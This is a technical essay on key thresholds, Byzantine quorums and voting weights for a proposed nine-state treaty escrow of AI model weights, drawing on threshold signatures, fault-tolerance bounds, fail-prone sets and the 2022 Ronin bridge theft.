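Separating the two steps makes a low key threshold possible but does not make it the best choice. Suppose two of the nine states are dishonest and a release order needs six signatures. In the worst case the designers can imagine, two honest states' key shares are also stolen or leaked before anyone notices. Whoever obtained them could combine them with the dishonest states' two shares and open the weights without an order if the key threshold were three or four, but not if it were five or six.

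Groth and Shoup take the opposite view of their own system, in which fewer than a third of the members may be dishonest. They write that a key threshold above *f* + 1 is "not particularly useful" there. That makes sense for a service whose other guarantees also fail if more members are dishonest. But in an escrow, a leak is permanent, while the states may be able to resolve contradictory orders through negotiation, so it is reasonable to protect the key against more dishonest states than the decision procedure can tolerate.

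A high key threshold has a drawback if the states disagree about an opening. Suppose four honest states and the two dishonest ones sign a release order, while the other three honest states vote against it. The dishonest states then withhold their key shares. The treaty obliges the three dissenters to provide theirs, but a government that considers the opening a disaster may be tempted to refuse. The key threshold determines how many of them must comply:

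| Key threshold | Colluding states needed to open the weights without an order | Dissenters who must provide their key shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

A threshold of four protects the key better than three, and the four honest signers can still open the weights without the dissenters' help. The remaining advantage of three is that the honest signers could open the weights even if one of them had lost its key share. A threshold of six gives the most protection against collusion, but two of the three dissenters would have to approve a decision they opposed.

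Some governments may see that as an advantage because it gives them a last chance to stop an opening. They may also distrust a design that relies on honest officials to check an order before releasing a key share. If an opening requires six key shares, a careless official in one country does less damage. The choice depends on whether members worry more about a wrongful opening or about dissenters who ignore a valid order, and the two-thirds rule for agreement does not settle it.

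### Shoup's two numbers

The signatures on a release order can themselves use a threshold scheme. Shoup (2000), in *Practical Threshold Signatures*, describes one in which *l* members each hold a share of a signing key, and any *k* of them can produce a single signature that outsiders check with one public key. He treats the number of shares needed, *k*, separately from the number of corrupted members, *t*, and requires only that

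t + 1 ≤ k ≤ l − t.

A valid signature then proves that at least *k* − *t* honest members approved the message. Earlier work had assumed that *k* = *t* + 1, so a signature proved only that at least one honest member had approved. If two of nine states are dishonest, *k* can be anything from three to seven. With *k* = 6, every valid order has the approval of at least four honest states.

Shoup developed the scheme for Byzantine agreement, where one short signature can replace a long list of signatures. *Random Oracles in Constantinople* (Cachin, Kursawe and Shoup, 2000) describes an agreement procedure that uses threshold signatures and makes no assumptions about how long messages take.

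The scheme produces an ordinary RSA signature. The order determines a number *x*, and the signature is a number *y* that gives *x* when raised to a public power *e*. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number.) Computing *y* directly requires a secret exponent *d*. The dealer splits *d* with one of Shamir's polynomials and gives state *i* the share *sᵢ*. To approve the order, state *i* publishes *x* raised to the power 2Δ*sᵢ*, where Δ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *l*, the number of states. For nine states, Δ is 362,880.

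Anyone can combine *k* of these numbers by raising each to a power based on Shamir's multipliers and multiplying the results, which adds up the shares in the exponent. Shamir's multipliers are fractions, and the factor Δ turns them into whole numbers. This matters because the states would need secret information to divide in the exponent. The result is

w = x^(4Δ²d), so that w^e = x^(4Δ²).

The public exponent *e* is a prime larger than *l*, so it has no factor in common with 4Δ². Euclid's algorithm therefore finds integers *a* and *b* such that 4Δ²*a* + *eb* = 1, and the signature is *y* = *w*^*a* · *x*^*b*.

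Nobody ever rebuilds *d*, so the states can use the same shares to sign any number of orders. Each state attaches a proof that its contribution is correct, which lets the others discard incorrect ones. Each can publish its contribution when it is ready, so the states do not have to be online at the same time. However, the finished signature does not reveal who signed, so nine governments that want to hold each other to account may prefer a plain list of six signatures, which is short enough to check one by one.

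### What a six-of-nine key withstands

A six-of-nine key stays secret even if five states collude. Agreement often requires fewer than a third of the members to be dishonest, but that limit does not apply to the key's secrecy. Shoup makes a similar point about signatures. In weaker schemes, signing takes more than *t* + 1 shares, where *t* is the maximum number of dishonest members, but security is lost as soon as one honest member reveals a share. In his scheme, which takes *k* shares to sign, security holds until *k* − *t* honest members have revealed theirs.

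If the nine states require six signatures for an order and six key shares to open the weights, the number of dishonest states they can withstand depends on what those states are trying to do:

| Aim of the dishonest states | How many it takes | How many the escrow withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Open the weights without any honest state's help | 6 | 5 |
| Block an opening | 4 | 3 |
| Get two contradictory orders approved when messages are late | 3 | 2 |

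The overlap between quorums sets the limit of two, which does not determine whether the key stays secret. If the states lowered the key threshold to three and still required six signatures, they could withstand the same number of dishonest states in the last row, but three colluders could open the weights.

Breidenbach and colleagues distinguish two settings in which rebuilding the key takes more than two thirds of the shares, which for nine members means at least seven. The "high-threshold" setting allows for corruption of all but one of the members needed to rebuild the key, or up to six of the nine. The "dual-threshold" setting, common where the key is used in a consensus protocol, allows for corruption of fewer than a third of the members, or up to two of the nine. The same seven-of-nine key can be used in either setting.

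## Counting dishonest and absent states separately

The classical bound *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 assumes that any faulty member may lie. It counts a government that loses contact after an earthquake the same as one that signs contradictory orders. Under this bound, a group that must tolerate three faulty members needs ten members in total. If the designers are confident that one of the three will only be out of contact, nine are enough.

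Two limits on the threshold for approving orders produce this result. The honest states within reach must be able to form a quorum, so *m* can be no higher than *n* − *d* − *a*. Any two quorums must also share an honest state, so 2*m* − *n* must be at least *d* + 1. Putting the highest permitted *m* into the second condition gives 2(*n* − *d* − *a*) − *n* ≥ *d* + 1, which rearranges to

n ≥ 3d + 2a + 1.

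The group therefore needs three more members for each dishonest state it must tolerate, and two more for each absent state. An absent state lowers the largest usable quorum by one, which shrinks the overlap between two quorums by two. Adding a member and raising the quorum by one enlarges the overlap by only one, so the group needs two new members to make up the loss. A dishonest state can also stay silent, so it too can require two new members. It requires a third because the overlap must contain one more member to be sure of including an honest one.

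*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) applies the same distinction to software for data centres. It separates omission failures, in which a machine fails to send messages but sends nothing incorrect, from commission failures, which are all the others. The operator chooses how many failures of either kind the system must tolerate and still respond (*u*, for "up"), and how many commission failures it must tolerate and still respond correctly (*r*, for "right"). The system then needs 2*u* + *r* + 1 machines. For a group with *d* dishonest and *a* absent states, *u* = *d* + *a* and *r* = *d*, so the formula becomes 3*d* + 2*a* + 1.

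In UpRight's terms, a system needs five machines to tolerate two crashes, and six if one of the two failed machines may be dishonest instead of crashed. The dishonest machine adds only one to the total because it replaces a crash that the operator has already allowed for. By the same reasoning, seven states can tolerate three absences, and nine can tolerate three failures of which up to two are dishonest.

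Clement and colleagues expect omissions to be more common than commission failures, which is one reason they let the operator set the two numbers separately. Absences also never endanger safety. An UpRight system with any number of silent machines may stop, but it does not contradict itself. A machine that crashes and recovers counts as absent while it is down and as correct afterwards, provided that it kept its records. (A state that has forgotten its votes belongs with the dishonest ones.)

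The mixed bound is well known among specialists. *Concurrent 2-round and 3-round BFT protocols under granular synchrony* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2026) describes constructions with 3*f* + 2*c* + 1 members, for *f* Byzantine and *c* crashed ones, as folklore. *SBFT* (Golan Gueta, Abraham and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula with a different guarantee. Its system has a fast procedure and an ordinary one, and *c* is the number of slow or crashed machines that the fast procedure can tolerate. With *f* = 2 and *c* = 1, the system has nine members and needs eight signatures to approve a request by the fast procedure, six by the ordinary one, and three to confirm the result to a user. Six is also the quorum that nine states need for orders when two of them are dishonest and one is absent, and three is also their lowest safe key threshold.

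Faster protocols can require additional members. Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino (2026), in *Orcaella*, note that recent protocols decide after two message delays instead of PBFT's three, but need at least 5*f* + 1 members if any silent member might also be signing contradictory messages. A group of nine could then tolerate only one faulty member. Shrestha, Kate and Nayak, in *Hydrangea*, offer a two-round procedure for favourable conditions, with an adjustable number of members above the mixed bound. Nine governments that issue a few orders a year can accept the delay of an extra round.

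### Six of nine, duty by duty

An escrow that requires six of nine for both orders and the key withstands five colluders, three missing or refusing states, or two states that sign contradictory orders, but not all of these at once. Five colluders, for example, could also refuse to take part. The protection that remains depends on how many states are dishonest:

| Dishonest states | Absences that still leave six honest states | Can they get contradictory orders approved when messages are late? | Can they open the weights alone? |
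|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No | No |
| 1 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 or 5 | They can block any opening | Yes | No |
| 6 or more | They can block any opening | Yes | Yes |

Consistency fails first, then availability, and secrecy last. That order suits an escrow whose members fear a leak most. It suits them less well if a command can do permanent damage, such as one to destroy the states' key shares.

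With two dishonest states and one absent, secrecy and availability allow any threshold *m* from three to six. Consistency requires 2*m* − 9 ≥ 3, so *m* must be at least six, and six is therefore the only threshold that provides all three. This justifies MacAskill's two thirds, but only for the quorum that approves orders, because a separate key threshold can be lower.

Six is also a good choice if the designers have misjudged how many states will be dishonest or absent. By the mixed bound, nine states can provide all three duties under ten combinations of *d* and *a*: no dishonest states and up to four absent, one dishonest and up to two absent, or two dishonest and up to one absent. A threshold of six works for all of these except no dishonest states and four absent, which requires a threshold of five. A threshold of seven works for six of the combinations, and a threshold of five works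 for five. The combinations are not equally likely, but the designers would need to be very confident in their forecast to choose another threshold for that reason.

A threshold of six leaves no room for honest disagreement in the worst case. If two dishonest states withhold their approval and a third is out of contact, all six remaining states must agree. A single honest government that thinks an opening is premature can then prevent it, although six other states might have been able to outvote it a week earlier, when the third state was still in contact.

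### Groups of other sizes

To survive a second absence as well as two dishonest states, the group needs 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 11 members. The threshold *m* can then be at most 11 − 4 = 7 for availability, and it must be at least 7 for consistency, which requires 2*m* − 11 ≥ 3. The only suitable threshold is therefore seven of eleven.

Seven is slightly less than two thirds of eleven, so if the treaty required two thirds, the threshold would be eight and the seven honest states within reach could not act. Adding only a tenth member would not provide for the second absence either, though with a threshold of seven it would let the group tolerate three dishonest states when no state is absent.

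The table below compares three common rules. Each cell gives the threshold, followed by three numbers in brackets: the most states that can collude without being able to open the weights, the most that can double-sign without being able to cause contradictory orders, and the most that can be missing or refuse while still leaving a quorum. The two-thirds threshold is rounded up where necessary.

| States | Bare majority | Two thirds | Unanimity |
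|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (2, 0, 2) | 4 (3, 2, 1) | 5 (4, 4, 0) |
| 7 | 4 (3, 0, 3) | 5 (4, 2, 2) | 7 (6, 6, 0) |
| 9 | 5 (4, 0, 4) | 6 (5, 2, 3) | 9 (8, 8, 0) |
| 11 | 6 (5, 0, 5) | 8 (7, 4, 3) | 11 (10, 10, 0) |
| 15 | 8 (7, 0, 7) | 10 (9, 4, 5) | 15 (14, 14, 0) |

In groups of these sizes, a bare majority never protects against contradictory orders if even one state is dishonest and messages are late. Enlarging the group only lets it keep working with more states absent. If the rule is unanimity, one missing state blocks every order, however large the group is.

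The two-thirds rule does better, but rounding makes its benefits uneven. When the group grows from nine to eleven, the threshold rises from six to eight, so the escrow still survives only three missing states. A threshold of seven would have let it survive four while protecting it against two double-signers. With fifteen states and a threshold of ten, the group can survive four dishonest states and one absent one, which requires all fifteen seats. A treaty that is likely to admit new members would work better if it specified how many dishonest and absent states the escrow must survive, and required the threshold to be recalculated whenever membership changes, instead of fixing a fraction.

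### Safety faults and liveness faults

The mixed bound is a special case of a more general trade. Let *s* be the number of members that might sign contradictory orders, and *l* the number that might fail to take part. Members that might do both count towards both numbers. The quorum can be at most *n* − *l*, and two quorums must share at least *s* + 1 members, so

n ≥ s + 2l + 1.

Setting *s* = *d* and *l* = *d* + *a* gives the mixed bound again. Each dishonest state adds three seats to the number required because it counts as both a safety fault, which adds one, and a liveness fault, which adds two.

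*Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* (Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang, 2020) proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for broadcast when delays have no limit. The proof resembles Dwork and colleagues' three-group argument, but the groups can differ in size. For example, a broadcast needs at least nine states to stay consistent despite two dishonest ones and to finish despite three faulty ones. Suppose there are only eight, and a dishonest treaty secretariat sends out contradictory orders. Two dishonest states can then support a different order in each of two groups of three honest states. Each group hears from five states and cannot wait for the other three, which might be faulty, so the two groups act on different orders.

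Hirt and colleagues set separate limits for consistency, for termination (every honest member eventually decides) and for validity (honest members who all start with the same position decide on it). Writing *t*<sub>c</sub>, *t*<sub>t</sub> and *t*<sub>v</sub> for the three limits, they showed that agreement without signatures requires

max(t<sub>c</sub>, t<sub>v</sub>) + 2t<sub>t</sub> < n and 2t<sub>v</sub> + t<sub>t</sub> < n.

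Nine states meet both conditions with limits of two for consistency and validity and three for termination. However, three is exactly a third of nine, and the procedure that Hirt and colleagues give for finishing with probability 1 requires *t*<sub>t</sub> to be less than a third of the number of members, unless the members share a source of random numbers. They left open whether this restriction is necessary, but showed that the members can avoid it by accepting a small chance of never finishing.

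The advantage of separate limits is that the guarantees fail one at a time. If three of the nine states are dishonest, a theorem that assumes at most two dishonest states gives no guarantee. Under these separate limits, the honest states still all reach a decision, but they may reach different ones.

*Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) extends the trade to groups with three kinds of faulty member. Besides Byzantine members, there are "benign" members, which may stall but never send conflicting messages, and "deceitful" members, which send conflicting messages but otherwise follow the rules. The group needs three seats for each Byzantine member, two for each benign member and one for each deceitful member, plus at least one more. Nine states could therefore include one Byzantine, one deceitful and two benign members, since these require 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 9 seats.

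The procedure can tolerate many deceitful members only because it stops them from causing delays. Every member signs its messages, and the honest members compare the messages they receive. Two conflicting messages signed by the same member prove that it cheated, so the others exclude it and carry on. Without this step, a member that kept contradicting itself could hold up a decision even if it never caused a disagreement.

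If the members can tolerate contradictory decisions for a while and reconcile them later, they need fewer seats. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that their procedure then requires only *n* ≥ 2*d* + *a* + 1 seats, where *d* is the number of Byzantine members and *a* the number of benign faulty members. This is the same condition as for a key that only has to be secret and available. States could use the lower requirement for orders that they can reverse, such as a temporary suspension, but could not safely use it to decide which country receives a copy of the weights.

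Key custody needs fewer states for a related reason, since rebuilding a key creates nothing to reconcile. A threshold that keeps the key from *s* colluders and survives *l* missing shares needs only *n* ≥ *s* + *l* + 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR*, found the same difference between blockchain tasks. Liveness faults count twice in their condition for ordering transactions, but only once in their conditions for storing the data and executing the transactions. They therefore assign ordering to one group of machines and the other tasks to smaller groups. An escrow could similarly let all nine states vote on orders while only six of them hold key shares. With two dishonest states and one absent among the six, a key threshold of three would still work.

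### States that would cheat but not stall

Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, use the term "alive-but-corrupt" for members that might attack safety but don't want to stop the system. Such a member will break any rule if doing so helps to produce contradictory decisions, but if it cannot succeed, it helps the group reach a valid decision. They have blockchains in mind, where spending the same money twice is profitable, while stopping the system usually is not and may cost a member its fees.

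Malkhi and colleagues' procedure uses two quorums. In one example, the members need votes from 70% of the group to settle on a provisional decision, and a user waits for votes from 80% before acting on it. The two quorums share at least 70% + 80% − 100% = 50% of the members. Decisions stay consistent if fewer than half of the members are faulty, counting both Byzantine and alive-but-corrupt ones, and the system keeps working if at most 20% are Byzantine. They describe this as tolerating 20% Byzantine members plus 30% alive-but-corrupt ones. In a group of 100, the exact numbers would be 20 and 29, because the overlap of 50 must include an honest member. The classical bound allows only 33 faulty members in total.

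A group of nine states with a single threshold of seven could tolerate two fully dishonest members and two alive-but-corrupt ones, if none were absent. With a threshold of six, the two fully dishonest members alone would be the most the group could tolerate without risking contradictory orders.

A state seems to fit this description if it would steal the weights given the chance but relies on the escrowed model to run its hospitals. It would give conspirators a copy of its key share but still supply the share whenever an opening was due. It would therefore raise the lowest safe key threshold without lowering the highest workable one, so the group would need one extra seat to tolerate it instead of two.

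The assumption is riskier for states than for blockchain operators, because a state can gain from stalling, for example by keeping the model from a rival or demanding concessions in return for its key share. Once it has stolen the weights, it no longer needs the escrow and could keep the model to itself by blocking later openings. Malkhi and colleagues acknowledge that their fault model does not specify what alive-but-corrupt members do when they are able to violate safety, and that these members may then stop helping the system to run.

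Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also object that alive-but-corrupt members, by definition, attack only if their coalition is large enough to succeed, which members of a real system cannot predict. A state might sign two contradictory orders, fail to get either approved, and still delay the group. Excluding states caught signing twice would prevent such delays but not theft. A state that secretly passes on its key share sends no contradictory messages, so the other states have no proof against it. Even if they found out and expelled it, it would still have its share, and they would have to deal a new set of shares.

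Designers would therefore be prudent to count a would-be thief as a fully dishonest state when they calculate availability. For secrecy, the two are equivalent, because a thief's share is dangerous whether or not the thief also stalls. A six-of-nine key can stay secret despite several would-be thieves. Two fully dishonest states and three would-be thieves would hold five shares between them, one short of the threshold.

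Flexible quorums may be more useful for giving some orders extra protection. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a user could wait for more votes before accepting a $1 million payment than a $5 one. Similarly, states might act on routine orders with six votes but require eight before they destroy their key shares. In Malkhi and colleagues' procedure, safety depends on the overlap between the larger quorum and the smaller one, here 6 + 8 − 9 = 5 states, so four dishonest states could not get contradictory orders approved.

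*Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) improves on this by adding a final vote. In the earlier procedure, an honest member may abandon a provisional decision if six members report that they are not bound by it, and most of those six can be dishonest. In the new one, each honest member locks permanently on the first outcome it sees and never casts a final vote for anything inconsistent with it. Two contradictory orders would then each need eight final votes. Any two groups of eight share at least seven states, so even six dishonest states could not get both orders approved. They could easily block either order, however, since two missing votes are enough. On the blockchain Ethereum, the final vote added about 4.25 minutes to each confirmation, a delay that would hardly matter to governments.

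### What changes when messages are prompt

The limit of two double-signers for a six-of-nine threshold applies when messages are late. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) sets separate limits for slow and prompt networks within one procedure. The number of safety faults tolerated on a slow network, plus twice the number of liveness faults tolerated on a prompt one, must be less than *n*. Nine states that want to survive three liveness faults on a prompt network can therefore survive at most two safety faults on a slow one, which matches the six-of-nine limit.

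The states can survive more safety faults when messages are prompt. If outsiders must be able to verify an order later from its signatures, the limits for safety and liveness faults on a prompt network must add up to less than *n*. The nine states can then survive five safety faults. Six dishonest states could sign any order without help, and an outsider could not tell that no honest state had approved it.

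The limit also depends on who receives the orders and what they do with them. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues worked out which combinations of safety and liveness are possible in sixteen settings. The settings differ in whether messages are prompt, whether the voting members are always online, and whether the people who act on the orders are always online and pass on what they receive. In an escrow, those people might be data centre operators or a team of inspectors.

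For prompt messages and voting members that are always online, the results are as follows:

| Observers | Fractions of dishonest members that the system can survive |
|---|---|
| Only listen to the voting members | The fractions for safety and liveness must add up to less than 1 |
| Pass on what they receive, but are sometimes offline | Any fraction for safety with less than half for liveness, or the reverse |
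| Pass on what they receive and are always online | Any fraction below 1 for both |

The first row follows from an attack. If nine states must be able to act with three missing, six signatures have to be enough. Six dishonest states can then send complete orders to two data centres, one for Canada and the other for Japan, and both operators will obey if they never communicate with each other.

They can prevent this by forwarding every order to each other and waiting before they act on it. Suppose messages take at most 24 hours. The Canadian operator receives an order at noon on Monday, forwards it to Japan and waits until noon on Tuesday. If the Japanese operator acted on a contradictory order before then, it must have forwarded that order before noon on Monday, so the Canadian operator will have seen it in time and will not act. If the Japanese operator has not yet acted, it now has the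 Canadian order and will refuse any other. This works even if all nine states are dishonest, although dishonest states that can produce two valid orders can stop both operators from acting.

Sridhar and colleagues note that the client software for Tendermint, a widely used agreement protocol, already stops when it detects two conflicting decisions. However, it may act on the first decision before the second arrives, and a waiting period would prevent this.

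An inspector who returns after a year offline may receive two complete and contradictory histories, each supported by half of the voting members. The inspector cannot tell which half is honest, because dishonest states can write a false history afterwards. An observer who was online throughout knows which messages arrived on time and can reject the rest.

Absent states weaken the guarantee in the second row. If the group must keep making decisions however many honest members are offline, it cannot have both protection against any number of dishonest members and liveness when almost half are dishonest. Dishonest members that stay silent look the same as honest ones that are offline, so the group has to carry on without them. The dishonest members can later produce their own record that contradicts what the group decided in their absence.

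When messages may be late, the observers' behaviour makes no difference. The safety fraction plus twice the liveness fraction can be no more than 1, the same trade as *n* ≥ *s* + 2*l* + 1. The waiting rule is still worth adding to a six-signature quorum. The quorum prevents contradictory orders when messages are late if at most two states are dishonest, and the waiting rule prevents the operators from acting on contradictory orders when messages are prompt, however many states are dishonest. With both in place, such orders could be carried out only if at least three states were dishonest and communications were delayed for long enough, unless the dishonest states also controlled one of the data centres and could ignore the waiting rule there.

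## Blocs of states and unequal voting weights

A threshold is based on the number of states, not on which ones they are. A group designed to tolerate two dishonest states can tolerate any two, but has no guarantee against three. This is reasonable if states fail independently. If five of nine states would fail together, the designers have to plan for losing all five at once.

In March 2022, thieves defeated a five-of-nine scheme by breaking into one company, Sky Mavis. The scheme protected users' cryptocurrency held in the bridge of Ronin, the blockchain network behind the game Axie Infinity. The bridge released money once five of its nine validators had signed the withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four validators, and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021 the Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. According to Ronin's *Community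 Alert* (2022), the arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission, so the thieves could get all five signatures through Sky Mavis.

Ronin's later account, *Back to Building*, traces the theft to a single employee whose access the attackers gained. From there they reached Sky Mavis's four validators and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. They took cryptocurrency worth about $622 million, according to Fortune (2022). Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user could not make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korea-based Lazarus Group.

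Counting validators individually, the bridge could withstand four dishonest ones, but a single break-in gave the attackers five signatures. Ronin blamed the small number of validators and aimed to increase it to 21 within months. Adding validators helps only if different organisations control them. Sky Mavis had originally set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the others, and it raised the threshold to eight after the theft. At eight, two missing validators are enough to stop every withdrawal, so an outage at a company that runs four of them would close the bridge.

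### Listing the groups that might fail together

Designers can use Malkhi and Reiter's fail-prone sets instead of a head count. These sets list the groups of members that might all fail together. Designers leave out any group contained in another, because a system that survives the failure of the larger group also survives the failure of the smaller one.

Malkhi and Reiter were responding to the criticism that break-ins may not be independent. Servers that are close together or have the same administrator may fall to the same attacker, and servers with identical hardware and software may have the same weaknesses. Allied states may likewise act together, neighbours may lose contact in the same war, and several governments may keep their key shares in the same model of device. If all nine states bought that model, one flaw could expose every key share, whatever the rule about who may open the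 weights.

Such a rule can name particular groups instead of setting a number. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are fail-prone sets. If the members of B₂ withhold their key shares, everyone else must still be able to open the weights. If the members of B₁ pool their shares, they must not be able to. These requirements conflict if the two sets cover the whole membership, *P*, because everyone outside B₂ is then inside B₁. Secrecy and availability together therefore require that, for every choice of two fail-prone sets,

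B₁ ∪ B₂ ≠ P.

If the list meets this condition, a suitable rule always exists. The designers can let a group open the weights whenever it includes everyone outside some fail-prone set. The honest states can then always open them. A fail-prone set could open them by itself only if it and another fail-prone set together included every member, which the condition rules out.

Consistency brings in a third set. The states outside B₁ must be able to approve an order without hearing from B₁, and the same goes for B₂. The only states certain to be in both groups are those that belong to neither set. If all of those fit inside a third fail-prone set, B₃, they may all be dishonest and sign two contradictory orders. Preventing this requires

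B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ≠ P.

Malkhi and Reiter showed that a quorum system for signed data exists exactly when no three fail-prone sets together include every member. If the fail-prone sets are all the groups of *f* members out of *n*, this condition becomes *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. The weaker condition that no two fail-prone sets together include every member becomes *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

Hirt and Maurer had found the same pair of conditions for multi-party computation, which states could use to run a model without reassembling its weights. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates the results. If corrupt members follow the protocol and only read what they can, the group can compute any function securely if and only if no two of the sets that might be corrupt cover the whole membership. If corrupt members can do anything, the condition is that no three of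 these sets cover it. The two-set condition is again enough if the members can broadcast messages reliably and accept a negligible chance of error.

These results assume a synchronous network, whereas Malkhi and Reiter's three-set condition applies when messages may be late. The three-set condition therefore has two separate causes, as 3*f* + 1 does. States that sign their messages and can rely on prompt delivery only need to meet the two-set condition.

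Malkhi and Reiter also consider members that fall into separate clusters, at most one of which fails at a time. If a whole cluster may fail, only the number of clusters matters. Two rival alliances cannot share an escrow that is both secret and available, even if each has 50 members. Three alliances can, and four can also keep the escrow consistent when messages are late.

### Nine founders and a bloc of five

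Suppose the designers of the nine-member escrow want it to survive the failure of either all the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) together or any two states. The list then consists of the bloc and 26 pairs, since the other ten pairs lie inside the bloc.

The bloc is a test case, not a prediction that these governments would conspire. MacAskill's plan for Forethought includes the five partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements could also make them fail together without any government intending it, for example if an intruder in a shared network copied all five key shares.

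No threshold can provide both secrecy and availability when the bloc holds five of the nine key shares. Secrecy requires a threshold of at least six, so that the bloc cannot reconstruct the key alone. Availability requires a threshold of at most four, because only four shares remain if the bloc withholds its own. The Ronin bridge had the same problem, since one break-in could obtain five of its nine signatures.

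However, the bloc and a pair cover at most seven states, so the two-set condition holds and some other rule must work. Following the construction above, the escrow could open for either of these groups:

- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, all four together
- any seven of the nine states

The bloc cannot open the weights without the help of two of the other four. If the whole bloc withholds its shares, the other four can open the weights. If any two states withhold theirs, seven remain.

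A dealer could implement this by splitting the same key twice with two unrelated polynomials, once among the four with a threshold of four and once among all nine with a threshold of seven. A similar rule needs only one polynomial. Each of the four gets two key shares and each bloc member gets one, for a total of 13, and the threshold is eight. The bloc's five shares are too few to recover the key, but the other four states have eight, which is enough. If any two states withhold their shares, at least nine are left.

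Both versions allow four states to open the weights without the United States or any of its Five Eyes partners. Washington might well refuse to join on those terms. The rule also depends on the four not being a bloc themselves. If the designers add the four to the list as a fail-prone set, that set and the Five Eyes together cover all nine founders, and no rule can provide both secrecy and availability. The same happens if the list contains the United States alone and the other eight founders as a group. Such a group is a realistic concern, because MacAskill suggests in his plan that other democratic countries form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington.

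Even with the original list, consistency is impossible when messages may be late. Together, the bloc, the pair of the Netherlands and Germany, and the pair of Japan and South Korea include all nine states. Suppose the bloc appears to be out of contact. The other four states must be able to act without it, and they order the model to run in Japan. To the bloc, Japan and South Korea appear to be missing, so the remaining seven states must also be able to act, and they order the model to run in Canada. Only the Netherlands and Germany belong to both groups, and if they are dishonest, they sign both orders.

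The founders could avoid this by accepting less availability for orders. Suppose an order needs the signatures of all four states outside the bloc, or of any eight states. The four and any group of eight share at least three states from outside the bloc, so neither the bloc nor a dishonest pair can make up the whole overlap. Any two groups of eight share at least seven states. No fail-prone set on the list can then get contradictory orders approved, but two states that refuse to sign can block every order if at least one of them is outside the bloc. The key can keep its own rule, so a stalled vote about where to run the model need not stop the states from rebuilding the key.

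The problem is much easier if the bloc would leak its shares but not withhold them. Fitzi and colleagues distinguish members that an adversary controls from members whose information it can only read. If an intruder can read all five bloc members' shares but cannot stop those states from cooperating, secrecy still requires a threshold of at least six. Availability now only has to survive the loss of two states, so the threshold can be as high as seven. A threshold of six of nine therefore works, and requiring six signatures on each order is enough to prevent two dishonest states from causing contradictory orders.

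In the same case, Fitzi and colleagues' conditions also allow the nine states to run the model by multi-party computation if they accept a negligible chance of error. They cannot eliminate that chance, because the bloc and two pairs together still include all nine states. MacAskill's threshold of six therefore suits a bloc with poor security better than a bloc that might refuse to cooperate.

Agreeing on a list of fail-prone sets could be harder than agreeing on a number. A treaty that named the Five Eyes as a possible conspiracy would offend the five signatories in that alliance. Malkhi and Reiter also point out that telling users which failures a system can survive reveals which ones it is vulnerable to. The states could publish only the resulting rule, but anyone who studied it could work out much of the reasoning behind it.

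### A state with 52 per cent of the votes

MacAskill's plan gives the founders equal roles in decrypting the weights but very unequal votes. Votes are allocated by equity, of which the United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing, and non-founding members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions require a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, require two thirds of the votes.

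Under a two-thirds rule, the United States can block a major decision but cannot make one alone. The other voters have 48 per cent between them, so they cannot reach 66.7 per cent without it. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, which the other founders can just provide if they all agree. If the other founders hold equal shares and one refuses, the United States needs votes from non-founding members.

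Suppose the votes total *W* and a decision needs *T* of them. A state with *w* votes can act alone if *w* ≥ *T*, and it can block a decision if *w* > *W* − *T*. Under a two-thirds rule, a state with more than one third of the votes can block any decision.

If key shares followed the same voting weights, the dealer could issue 100 shares, give the United States 52 and set the threshold at 67. The United States could then keep the model weights locked indefinitely. The other members, with 48 shares, could unlock them without the United States only if the threshold were 48 or less, but then the United States could unlock them alone. Preventing that requires a threshold of at least 53. A state with most of the key shares therefore causes the same problem as a bloc with most of the members.

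Giving each founder one key share and setting the threshold at six avoids this problem, but it can leave founders with the technical ability to carry out a release they have no legal authority to make. If the United States voted down a release, six other founders could still carry it out.

Unequal votes also weaken consistency. Two groups that each have two thirds of the votes must share at least one third, but the United States alone has more than that. If it were dishonest, it could get one order approved with the votes of the other founders and a contradictory order approved with 15 per cent of the votes from non-founding members. The plan's main proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. Any two groups of six founders share at least three, so the United States would need two accomplices among the other founders.

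The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that second test and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. Companies may buy equity but may not vote, which could increase the United States' share of the votes cast. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer and the project counted only the equity held by countries, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 points. That is exactly two thirds, so it could make every major decision alone. However, the proposal gives the United States' share of the votes as 52 per cent, so MacAskill may not intend the count to work this way. A treaty would have to specify whether the total includes non-voting shares.

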